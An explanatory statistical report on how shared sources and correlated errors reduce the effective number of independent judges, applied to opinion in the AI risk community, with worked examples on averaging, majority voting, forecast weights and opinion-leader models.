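# The effective number of independent judges in the AI risk community

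## What counts as an independent judge

The effective number of independent judges measures how much a group's pooled opinion is worth when its members may share mistakes. It is the number of independent people whose pooled opinion would be as good as the group's. The idea comes from statistics and the theory of voting and applies to any group whose members learned a subject from the same sources. One such group is the AI risk community, which consists of the researchers, forecasters and forum users who treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a serious possibility and discuss it in overlapping venues.

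Suppose ten members of the AI risk community each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. If each reached that figure alone, from different evidence, their agreement would give an outsider good reason to take it seriously. But if all ten took the figure from one essay, any mistake in the essay's argument would affect all ten estimates, so for the purpose of learning the true risk, the ten people count as one judge. The figure could still be right, since the essayist may be an excellent judge, but her readers' agreement adds no evidence for it.

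Most real groups fall between these two cases. Their members read some of the same things and do some of their own thinking, so they share only some of their mistakes. Determining where a group falls requires a few definitions.

### Agreement and error correlation

A judge is anyone who answers a question that has a true answer. The judge's error is the difference between the answer and the truth. Two judges agree when they give the same answer, and they can do so because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Error correlation, written ρ, describes how strongly their errors move together across many questions. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical up to scale. (It can also fall below 0, when one judge tends to guess too high where the other guesses too low.)

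People often take agreement as a sign of correlated error, and it is a poor one. Take two forecasters who predict how many AI laws each of ten countries will pass in a year:

| Country | True number | Judge A | Judge B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
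| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A and B agree on nine of the ten countries, but their errors have zero correlation. The product of their errors is +1 for country 3, −1 for country 7 and 0 for the rest, so the products add up to zero. Since A's errors also average zero, the correlation formula needs no further correction. The two agree so often because each is right on eight of the ten countries.

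Judge C makes the same mistake as A on country 3 and gets every other country right, including country 7. If C replaces B, agreement with A stays at nine countries out of ten, but the error correlation ρ jumps to about 0.75. Because B and C differ in only one answer, this jump also shows that ten questions are far too few to measure a correlation.

With yes/no questions there is a simple formula for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. If two independent judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they will both be right, or both be wrong, on a share of questions equal to

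p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two judges who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of questions by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another comparison of people and vision models, gives this figure as a reason to distrust raw overlap. Geirhos and colleagues subtract the chance figure from the observed agreement, then divide by one minus the chance figure, which is the largest difference possible. When two judges are equally accurate, the result equals their error correlation. So if the 95% judges agree on 95% of questions, their error correlation is about 0.47, even though their agreement is only 4.5 percentage points above chance.

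With the correction, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of quite different design were more consistent with one another in their errors than humans were with other humans. Consistency between networks and humans was close to chance in two of their three main experiments.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that if answers are scored only as right or wrong, two judges who are always wrong in different ways come out as perfectly consistent. That would be absurd for risk estimates. If the true chance of an event is 20%, judges who answer 1% and 90% are both wrong, but their errors point in opposite directions and would partly cancel in an average. This report therefore defines error as the signed difference between the answer and the true value wherever answers are numbers.

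Good judges' answers should be correlated, because they all follow the truth. In the table, this is why A and B both give high numbers for country 4 and low ones for country 9. Judges are conditionally independent if, once the truth is known, learning one judge's answer doesn't help predict another's. Someone who already knows that country 4 passed nine laws learns nothing about A's forecast by looking at B's. The essay's readers are far from conditionally independent. Even if we knew that the true risk was 3%, we could still infer what the other nine had said from hearing one reader say 20%.

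This can happen even if the readers have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent whenever the voters do not influence each other. A secret ballot stops voters from swaying one another, but their votes can still be correlated because they all heard the same witness.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

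The case for pooling opinions at all goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, who in 1785 asked how likely a majority is to be right. His theorem assumes the following:

- there are two alternatives, and one of them is correct;
- an odd number n of voters decide by simple majority;
- each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half;
- the voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

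Under these assumptions, the more voters there are, the more likely the majority is to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows without limit. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020), the approach to certainty follows directly from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in 1785. Condorcet's new contribution was to show that the probability keeps rising as voters are added.

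The probability itself is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of the voters can be right. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, write it in the standard form:

$$P(n,p)=\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

If independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is correct about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and 98% with 101. If they are each right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and with 101 voters it is correct about 2% of the time.

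Arrhenius and Markström review later proofs that relax some of these assumptions. Voters need not be equally good, as long as their average probability of being right stays above one half by a fixed margin. They also need not be strictly independent, if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. Negative correlation even helps. Arrhenius and Markström describe an artificial jury in which a bare majority always votes correctly, but a different bare majority each time. With 101 members, the jury is always right even though each member is right only slightly more than half the time.

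Strong positive correlation between voters can remove the benefit of having many of them. If 101 voters all copy one author who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, which is no better than a single voter.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how large the loss can be. He had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the truth. Each model was right about two thirds of the time. If their votes had been independent apart from the shared difficulty of the items, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent votes would have produced fewer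 than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimated their effective number at 2.18.

Those judges were machines doing a narrow task, and the "truth" was itself decided by a vote, so the figure does not carry over to people who think about AI risk. But it is a reason not to assume that nine differently built judges are worth close to nine independent ones.

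### One group can have several effective numbers

An effective number is the number of independent judges who would do as well as the group, so it depends on what the judges are supposed to do well. A group can pool its opinions by voting or by averaging. Majority voting requires people who are right more often than not, while averaging requires people whose errors cancel, so that the group as a whole leans neither too high nor too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this lack of bias as the essential and suspicious assumption behind the averaging version of the theorem. The best-known success of pooled estimates used the median instead of the mean. The English statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of the slaughtered weight of an ox at a cattle fair in 1906 and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight.

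The two methods can also give different results for the same votes. For example, the 101 voters from earlier, who are each right 60% of the time, might share a source. On one question in ten, the source misleads all of them and every voter is wrong. On the other nine, the voters are independent and each has a two-in-three chance of being right, so each is still right 60% of the time overall.

The majority in this group is right about 90% of the time, because it is almost never wrong unless the source is. The majority of about 40 independent voters, each right 60% of the time, would be right about as often, so by this measure the group counts as about 40 independent judges.

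Someone interested in averages would look instead at how much the share of correct votes swings from question to question. It usually sits near two thirds, then drops to zero when the source misleads. Six independent voters would produce roughly that much scatter, by the usual formula for the variance of an average. The group is worth about 40 judges or about six, and neither figure is a mistake. (It has another odd property. If all 101 voters ever agree, they are almost certainly wrong.)

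*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this gap in language models. The study used ten judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt each, that picked the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. According to the paper, this effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one set of 400 items, a mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. Three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time because they were individually more accurate, averaging 92% against 78% for the mixed panel. On a second set of items, where the leading models lost most of that advantage, the mixed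 panel's majority was more accurate.

The pattern of shared error matters as well as its amount. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one vulnerable subgroup of judges, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as the panel's majority decisions get worse.

The effective number of judges doesn't measure their skill. If the AI risk community turned out to have only three or four independent judges, its view of the risk could still be correct, but the number of people who hold that view should give an outsider less confidence in it.

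### The community's founding texts

Many members of the AI risk community learned about the problem from a few early works, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the Sequences mostly between 2006 and 2009. They are blog essays on probability, cognitive bias and clear thinking, and some argue that a very capable AI would not share human values unless its makers took great care. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and the essays moved there. LessWrong became the main online meeting place of the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism and AI safety research, and LessWrong users still draw much of their vocabulary from the Sequences.

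Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be very hard to control, and that its builders might have only one chance to get its goals right. The book reached academics and technologists who had never visited a rationalist forum, but forum users read it too, and LessWrong ran a weekly reading group on it from September 2014. Bostrom had also written with Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI, and *Superintelligence* discusses at some length a proposal by Yudkowsky for what goals to give a powerful machine. A reader who came to the subject through both men's work was therefore relying partly on the same source twice.

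## How correlated errors limit the value of averaging forecasts

In the simplest case, the gain from averaging a group's forecasts depends only on the number of judges and the correlation between their errors.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n judges forecast the same quantities, and over many questions each judge's errors average zero and have variance σ². The variance is then the average squared error, so a smaller variance means a more accurate judge. If we assume for now that every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, the product of two judges' errors averages ρσ², which is called the covariance.

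The group's error is the average of its members' errors, (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring it gives n² products, all divided by n². In n of these products a judge's error multiplies itself, and each of them averages σ². The other n(n − 1) products pair two different judges, and each averages ρσ². Adding them up gives

$$\text{variance of the average}=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

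When ρ is 0, the variance of the average forecast is σ²/n, so the average of a hundred judges' forecasts has a hundredth of one judge's variance. Averaging does not reduce the variance at all when ρ is 1, because it stays at σ² for any n.

The same expression can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The first term is the variance of the shared error, which comes from sources common to the group. The second term comes from private errors, which are specific to each judge. Only the second term is divided by n, so only it shrinks as the group grows.

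Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used this formula to study how many respondents a survey of economic forecasters needs. They showed that adding one forecaster to a group of k lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/[k(k + 1)], which falls roughly with the square of the group's size. With ρ at 0.5, going from one forecaster to five cuts the variance from σ² to 0.6σ². Adding another fifteen lowers it only to 0.525σ².

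Five forecasters achieve 80% of the reduction that an unlimited crowd would achieve, and they do so at any ρ below 1, because the share is always 1 − 1/k. What ρ determines is how much reduction there is to be had. At 0.8, which is about what Diebold and colleagues fitted for forecasts of US economic growth, even an unlimited crowd removes only a fifth of one forecaster's variance. (These are averages over all possible groups of five. Some groups do much better than others, so a survey that could not choose its five well might still want more.)

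The derivation assumes that the judges have no common bias. If every judge is five points too high on every question, the correlation between their errors won't reflect this bias, because it measures how the errors vary together around their averages.

### The effective number and its ceiling

A group of m independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

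$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{1}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}$$

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n goes to zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. For any positive ρ, adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, as long as all the judges are correlated in the same way.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
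| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A fairly small group gets close to the ceiling on the effective number. Reaching 90% of it takes 81 judges when ρ is 0.1, 21 when ρ is 0.3 and nine when ρ is 0.5. So in a community with thousands of members, even doubling the membership would barely change the effective number, whereas halving ρ would double the ceiling.

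Survey statisticians met this problem before forecasters did. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from 20 people in one village than from 20 people scattered across the country. Leslie Kish called this loss the design effect in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling plan used, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of m people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A poll of 1,000 people, with 20 in each of 50 villages and a correlation of 0.05, has a design effect of 1.95 and is about as precise as a simple random sample of 513 people.

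The effective number of judges is equivalent to Kish's effective sample size for a poll taken in a single village. Pollsters can increase their effective sample size without limit by polling more villages. If all the judges share sources with one another, adding more of them raises the effective number only up to a ceiling.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied the idea to expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They calculated how many independent experts would leave a decision maker as uncertain as J experts whose errors all have pairwise correlation ρ, and got J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ]. They called the upper bounds on this number "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) retraces the argument.

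Broomell and Budescu note that the psychologist Robin Hogarth derived an essentially equivalent expression in 1978 to predict how well the average of a group's opinions would track the truth. But his formula uses the correlation between the judges' opinions, while Clemen and Winkler's uses the correlation between their errors. Opinions are usually more correlated than errors because good judges all follow the truth. Using the correlation of opinions in the error formula therefore tends to underestimate the effective number.

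### Why a shared mistake is so easy to make

Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses Mahalanobis distance to explain geometrically why adding more correlated experts usually helps so little. Two judges are enough to show the idea.

Two judges' errors can be plotted with one dot per question, with judge A's error on the horizontal axis and judge B's on the vertical. If the judges are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the dots form a round cloud centred on zero. If their errors are positively correlated, the cloud stretches into an ellipse along the diagonal where their errors are equal. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. A point on the ellipse's long axis therefore has a smaller Mahalanobis distance than a point equally far from the centre on the short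 axis.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre to the point where both judges are too high by σ, the typical size of one judge's error, is 2 in the round cloud and 1.25 in a cloud with ρ = 0.6. These values equal the effective numbers of judges in the two pairs. In a group of any size, the squared distance to the point where every judge is too high by σ equals the group's effective number.

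The effective number measures how unusual it would be for everyone to be wrong together. When 100 independent judges agree, a joint error of size σ is so far outside the cloud of likely errors that an outsider can almost rule it out. When ρ is 0.6, the squared distance for 100 judges is only about 1.7, so the same joint error would be ordinary.

### Schools of thought

No real group has the same ρ for every pair, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still holds on average. For any pattern of accuracies and correlations, the variance of the pooled forecast, averaged over every possible subgroup of k judges, follows the same formula with σ² replaced by the average variance and ρ replaced by the average covariance divided by the average variance. Since a whole group has only one subgroup of its own size, the formula is exact for the plain average of everyone in it.

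The formula can work well even when the correlations between judges are uneven. The nine language models in Kohli's panel had pairwise error correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. Putting the mean into the formula gives an effective number of 2.18. Kohli's separate estimate, from the eigenvalues of the full correlation matrix, was 2.16.

The ceiling of 1/ρ is less certain. Hossain and colleagues warn that it is not a general bound when correlations follow some other pattern. The average ρ describes the judges already in the group, and new judges may be correlated with them quite differently.

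A simple way to allow for this is to divide the group into k schools of thought of equal size. Two members of the same school have error correlation ρw, and two members of different schools have the lower correlation ρb. If the schools are large, private errors average out within each one, and the school's average forecast has a variance of ρwσ². The averages of two different schools have a covariance of ρbσ². Averaging across the k schools then works just like averaging across k judges, and the effective number approaches

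$$\frac{k}{\rho_w+(k-1)\rho_b}$$

With three schools, ρw = 0.6 and ρb = 0.1, this comes to 3/(0.6 + 0.2) = 3.75. The result can exceed the number of schools because a large school counts as more than one judge, here 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Adding schools raises the effective number of judges much more than adding members to existing schools. Three schools of 30 people each already have an effective number of 3.69, and unlimited recruitment within them could add only 0.06. A fourth large school would raise the number to 4.44. As more schools were added, the number would approach 1/ρb, which is 10.

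The effective number is lower if the schools differ in size and everyone's forecast gets the same weight. Suppose one school holds 90% of the people and the other two hold 5% each. With the same correlations, the effective number falls from 3.75 to 1.97, because the plain average now mostly reflects one school's opinion. Averaging within each school first, and then across the three, would restore the 3.75. So an effective number for the AI risk community depends on how evenly its members divide among schools, as well as on how many schools there are.

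*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a mild version of this pattern in a panel of 21 AI judges. Error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a new prompt for an existing model helped much less than adding a new model family. But even with unlimited new families, each correlated at 0.34 with the rest, the effective number would only reach about 2.9. When ρb is nearly as high as ρw, most of the shared error is common to all the schools, so adding another school doesn't remove it.

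Schools can also differ in accuracy. Suppose the errors of school X have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, while those of school Y have a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. One or two judges from X are better than the same number from Y, but with three or more, Y's average is better. In large groups, the variance of the average is near 0.6 for X and 0.3 for Y. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the general result for mixed groups. In a small group, the most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority, but in a large group, the type with the least covariance among its own members should dominate. A community of thousands is a large group, so a school that is slightly less accurate but whose members' errors covary less could deserve most of the weight.

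### What one outsider adds

If 100 insiders, people in the AI risk community who learned the problem from the same texts, have an error correlation of 0.6, their effective number of independent judges is 1.656. Recruiting another 900 people like them would raise it to only 1.666.

Suppose one outsider joins the original 100 insiders. He is as accurate as any of them, and his errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each of theirs. How much he improves the average forecast depends on the weight he gets.

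The insiders are interchangeable, so their average can stand in for all of them, and the problem becomes one of combining two forecasts. Write V_A and V_B for the error variances of the two forecasts and C for their covariance. The weight on B that gives the combination the smallest variance is

$$w_B=\frac{V_A-C}{V_A+V_B-2C}$$

If σ² is 1, the insiders' average has a variance of 0.604, the outsider has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.1. The best weight on the outsider is 0.504/1.404, or about 36%, which leaves about 0.64% for each insider. The combined forecast has a variance of 0.423, equivalent to 2.36 effective judges. The outsider adds 0.71 effective judges, about 70 times the gain from adding 900 more insiders.

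| Weight on the outsider | Effective number | Change from insiders alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same as each insider) | 1.68 | +0.03 |
| 10% | 1.93 | +0.28 |
| 25% | 2.27 | +0.62 |
| 36% (the best weight) | 2.36 | +0.71 |
| 50% | 2.22 | +0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.66 |

A plain average of all 101 people gives the outsider the same weight as each of the 100 insiders, which wastes about 96% of what he could add. His forecast contains information that nobody else's does, but the insiders' shared opinion gets 100 times as much weight.

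Diebold and colleagues cite a proof that equal weights are best if and only if the sum of a judge's variance and covariances with the other judges is the same for every judge. This condition holds when judges have equal variances and one common ρ, and also when they belong to schools of equal size. In the outsider example, the sum is 60.5 for each insider and 11 for the outsider, so equal weights do badly.

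A rough estimate of the best weight is enough, because any weight between a quarter and a half captures at least three quarters of the gain. Someone who counted "the insiders" and "the outsider" as one voice each would therefore do nearly as well as someone who knew the best weight exactly.

That reasoning assumes the outsider is as accurate as the insiders. Insiders may doubt this, and they often say that critics haven't understood the arguments. Suppose they are right and the outsider's error variance is twice an insider's, while the correlation stays at 0.1. His best weight falls to 20%, but he still adds 0.30 effective judges, about 30 times as much as 900 more insiders would. Giving him half the weight, however, would reduce the effective number to 1.39, lower than if he were left out.

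### When the best weights turn negative

The general version of this calculation uses the variances and covariances of all the forecasts' errors to find the weights that minimize the variance of the combined forecast. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 works, notes that Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but abandoned it as unusable because he didn't know how the errors were distributed. Modern work on the subject dates from the late 1960s, especially a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and still faces the problem of unknown error distributions.

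When judges' errors are highly correlated, the best weight for a judge can be negative. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains how this happens. Suppose judge B always makes the same error as judge A, but twice as large. If the truth is 8 and A forecasts 10, B will forecast 12. Giving A a weight of 2 and B a weight of −1 produces 20 − 12 = 8, which is the truth, and the same weights work for an error of any size. B is useful only because the gap between the two forecasts shows which way both are wrong and by how much. With two forecasters, the less accurate one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation between their errors, ρ, is greater than the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

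In larger groups, even modest correlations can reduce a judge's best weight to zero or below. In a group of four authors with independent errors and one equally accurate reader, whose errors have a 0.25 correlation with each author's, the reader's best weight is exactly zero. This is because her forecast is effectively the average of the four authors' forecasts plus some noise of her own. If the correlations are 0.3, her best weight is about −8%, and adding her to an equally weighted average makes it less accurate, lowering the effective number of judges from 4 to 3.4.

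The arithmetic is sound, but the formula gives strange results at the extremes. In the example where B doubles A's error, a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1 would make the two forecasters worth 13 judges as good as A, and the number grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Morrison and Schmittlein showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results of this kind when the covariance matrix is nearly singular, meaning that one judge's error can be calculated almost exactly from the others'. Nobody would believe that two people with nearly the same opinion are worth 13 judges. The result requires knowing almost perfectly that B's errors are twice A's.

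In practice, people have to estimate these figures from past forecasts, and small mistakes have large effects. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 10% larger than another's and the true correlation between their errors is 0.95. The best weight on the weaker forecaster is then −0.38. It would be +0.04 if the correlation were 0.90, and −0.88 if it were 0.97. With a record of only 20 questions, an estimate of the correlation could easily fall anywhere from 0.88 to 0.98, which is too imprecise to determine whether to ignore the weaker forecaster or subtract most of his forecast. If errors in the accuracy estimates swapped the two forecasters' ranks, the better one would get the negative weight.

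In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined predictions of US economic growth from four leading econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The models' errors were highly correlated, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, which made the calculated weights very unstable. In one extreme case, based on only five past quarters, the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%, but the combined forecast was that the economy would shrink by 9%.

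Estimating the weights from 20 past quarters was safer, but a plain average still had a mean squared error 17.6% lower. Weighting each model only by its accuracy, ignoring correlations, did about as well as the plain average. Even a rule of always following whichever model had been worst in the previous quarter beat the supposedly optimal weights by 10.6%. Clemen's review reports that, in other comparisons too, ignoring correlations when setting weights is usually better. A later analysis, *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identifies the instability of estimated weights as an important reason.

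Equal weights worked better here than in the outsider example, where they lost nearly all the benefit, because the four econometric models were about equally accurate and about equally correlated. Their best weights were therefore close to equal, and trying to improve on equal weights mostly added noise. An outsider with a correlation of 0.1 to a group whose members are correlated at 0.6 is a much larger departure from equal correlation, and a rough estimate is enough to detect it.

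Some methods keep part of the gain from optimal weights without the instability. The usual one replaces negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is seldom the best cut-off, and chose one from the data instead. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. That survey has a long record of resolved questions from which to choose a cut-off, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record.

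When the record is short, it helps to estimate fewer quantities. Clemen and Winkler suggest treating forecasters as interchangeable within each type, while allowing the types to differ. One hundred judges have 4,950 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate reliably from any realistic record of AI forecasts. Sorting the judges into three schools leaves two to estimate, ρw and ρb.

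## How an influential author changes a majority vote

The averaging formula applies to numerical forecasts. Many questions about AI risk, such as whether a given safety method will work, have only two answers, and outsiders often judge them by counting the experts on each side. How many independent judges such a count is worth depends on both how correlated the experts' errors are and what makes them err together. The standard case in voting theory is a single source that every voter sometimes copies.

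### The opinion leader model

The model has one opinion leader, who announces an answer but does not vote. Each voter copies her answer with probability π. Otherwise he follows his private signal, the conclusion he would reach without her, which is right with probability p. Voters decide independently whether to copy, and their private signals are conditionally independent, so the leader's mistakes are the only shared error.

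*13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, already included a symbol for the probability that a voter sides with an opinion leader. The usual reference is *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), whose results were meant to apply to both juries and machines that work as long as most of their parts do. *To Lead or to be Led*, by Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), lists lobbyists and pundits as leaders, but also extreme conditions that disturb many sensors at once. Since the leader need not be a person, a widely read book would also qualify.

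Suppose that private signals and the leader are each right 60% of the time, and that each voter copies the leader with probability π = 0.5. When the leader is right, half the voters copy the correct answer and 60% of the rest find it themselves, so each voter is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. When she is wrong, only voters who ignore her can be right, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Over many questions, each voter is right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of the time, the same as without a leader.

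The leader's influence removes the advantage of a majority vote. In a large group, the share of correct votes is close to 80% when she is right and 30% when she is wrong, so the majority matches her answer and is right 60% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right, no leader | Majority right, π = 0.1 | Majority right, π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 63.0% |
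| 11 | 75.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 60.0% |

With π at 0.5, the majority is most accurate with five voters and gets less accurate as more join. A small group sometimes overrules a mistaken leader because its independent thinkers happen to outnumber the copiers, but this rarely happens in a large group. Three independent voters would be right 64.8% of the time, so no group in the last column is as accurate as three independent judges, and a large group is exactly as accurate as one.

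### From copying to correlation

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, worked out how much error correlation a leader produces. If she is as competent as the voters, the probability that two given voters are both right is

$$p\,[\pi+(1-\pi)p]^2+(1-p)\,[(1-\pi)p]^2=p^2+\pi^2p(1-p)$$

The first term covers the questions that the leader gets right and the second those that she gets wrong. Two independent voters would both be right with probability p², so the covariance is π²p(1 − p). A single vote has variance p(1 − p), and dividing the covariance by it gives

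$$\rho=\pi^2$$

π is squared because two votes are correlated only when both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π².

When voters copy the leader half the time, ρ is only 0.25, and the averaging formula gives a ceiling of four effective judges. If the same group takes a majority vote, it is equivalent to only one judge. The results differ because averaging depends on how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, while a majority vote depends only on whether that share crosses one half.

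The gap can also go the other way. The 101 voters whose source misled them all on one question in ten were worth about 40 judges by majority vote and about six by averaging. Their source rarely misled them but did great damage when it did, whereas the opinion leader is wrong on four questions in ten and the majority follows her each time.

The votes in the leader's group contain more information than the majority verdict uses. About 80% of voters choose the winning answer when she is right, and about 70% do when she is wrong. With 1,001 voters, an observer who knew p and π exactly could almost always find the right answer by accepting majorities above 75% and reversing those below it. But if π were really 0.6, a mistaken leader would produce a 76% majority, and the observer would accept it. Negative weights in averages can also give wrong answers when the parameters are misestimated.

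### How much copying is too much

The leader controls a large vote only if enough people copy her. When she is wrong, each voter is right with probability (1 − π)p. As long as this exceeds one half, a large majority will be right in spite of her. Solving (1 − π)p > ½ for π gives the condition

$$\pi<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

If voters judging alone are right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the threshold for π, the probability that a voter follows the leader, is 1/6. At π = 0.1, voters are right 64% of the time when the leader is right and 54% when she is wrong. Both figures are above one half, so the majority converges on the truth as the group grows, though more slowly than it would without her.

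The error correlation is then 0.01, so averaging any number of judges is equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. A group of 1,001 is equivalent to about 91 independent judges when their judgments are averaged and about 190 when they vote by majority. Adding more judges can raise the averaging figure by at most nine. The majority-vote figure has no limit, and in very large groups each extra voter adds about 0.16 of an independent one.

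| Private accuracy p | Threshold for π | ρ at the threshold | Averaging ceiling at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 121 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.082 | 12.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 5.1 |

The harder the question, the fewer voters need to copy a leader for that leader to decide the vote. The threshold never exceeds 0.5, because once more than half the voters copy one source, that source decides the vote even if everyone else judges perfectly. If private signals are right only 51% of the time, 2% of voters copying the leader is enough. So if nobody can judge the risk from advanced AI much better than chance, a very small amount of copying would decide any poll on it.

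A low error correlation does not protect a majority vote from an influential author. At p = 0.6, voters with a ρ of 0.03 would have an averaging ceiling of 33 judges, and most analysts would consider them nearly independent. But if one leader produced that correlation, their majority would be no more accurate than her opinion alone.

Karge and colleagues proved a more general version in which voters can approve any number of alternatives and differ in competence, and some can be unreliable or even malicious. The private signals need only favour the truth over the strongest rival by a margin of Δp on average. The threshold is Δp/(Δp + 1), which equals 1 − 1/(2p) for a choice between two answers. It doesn't depend on how often the leader is right, because it concerns only the cases where she is wrong.

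They also give the number of voters that guarantees a chosen level of accuracy. With five alternatives and a margin of 0.3, their simpler formula asks for 98 voters to guarantee 95% accuracy when nobody copies. If each voter copies a leader with probability 0.1, it asks for 304. (These are worst-case guarantees, so a real group might manage with fewer.)

When the leader's influence is just below the threshold, the majority still converges on the right answer as the group grows, but too slowly to help much in practice. If voters who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and each voter has a 16% chance of following the leader (π = 0.16, just under the threshold of one sixth), a majority would need roughly 42,000 voters to overrule a mistaken leader 95% of the time, but the AI risk community has only thousands of members.

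### Leaders who are better or worse than their followers

An author might understand a question much better than her readers. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of many minds*, which examines whether courts can rely on the judgement of large numbers of people, let the leader's competence differ from the voters'. If she is right with probability p̂, each voter is right with probability μ = πp̂ + (1 − π)p, and Karge shows that

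$$\rho=\frac{\pi^2\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If p = 0.6 and π = 0.5 as before, but the leader is right 90% of the time, individual voters' accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. A large group's majority vote is right 90% of the time, which is no better than the leader alone. The error correlation falls to 0.12 because a leader who is seldom wrong gives her followers few mistakes to share.

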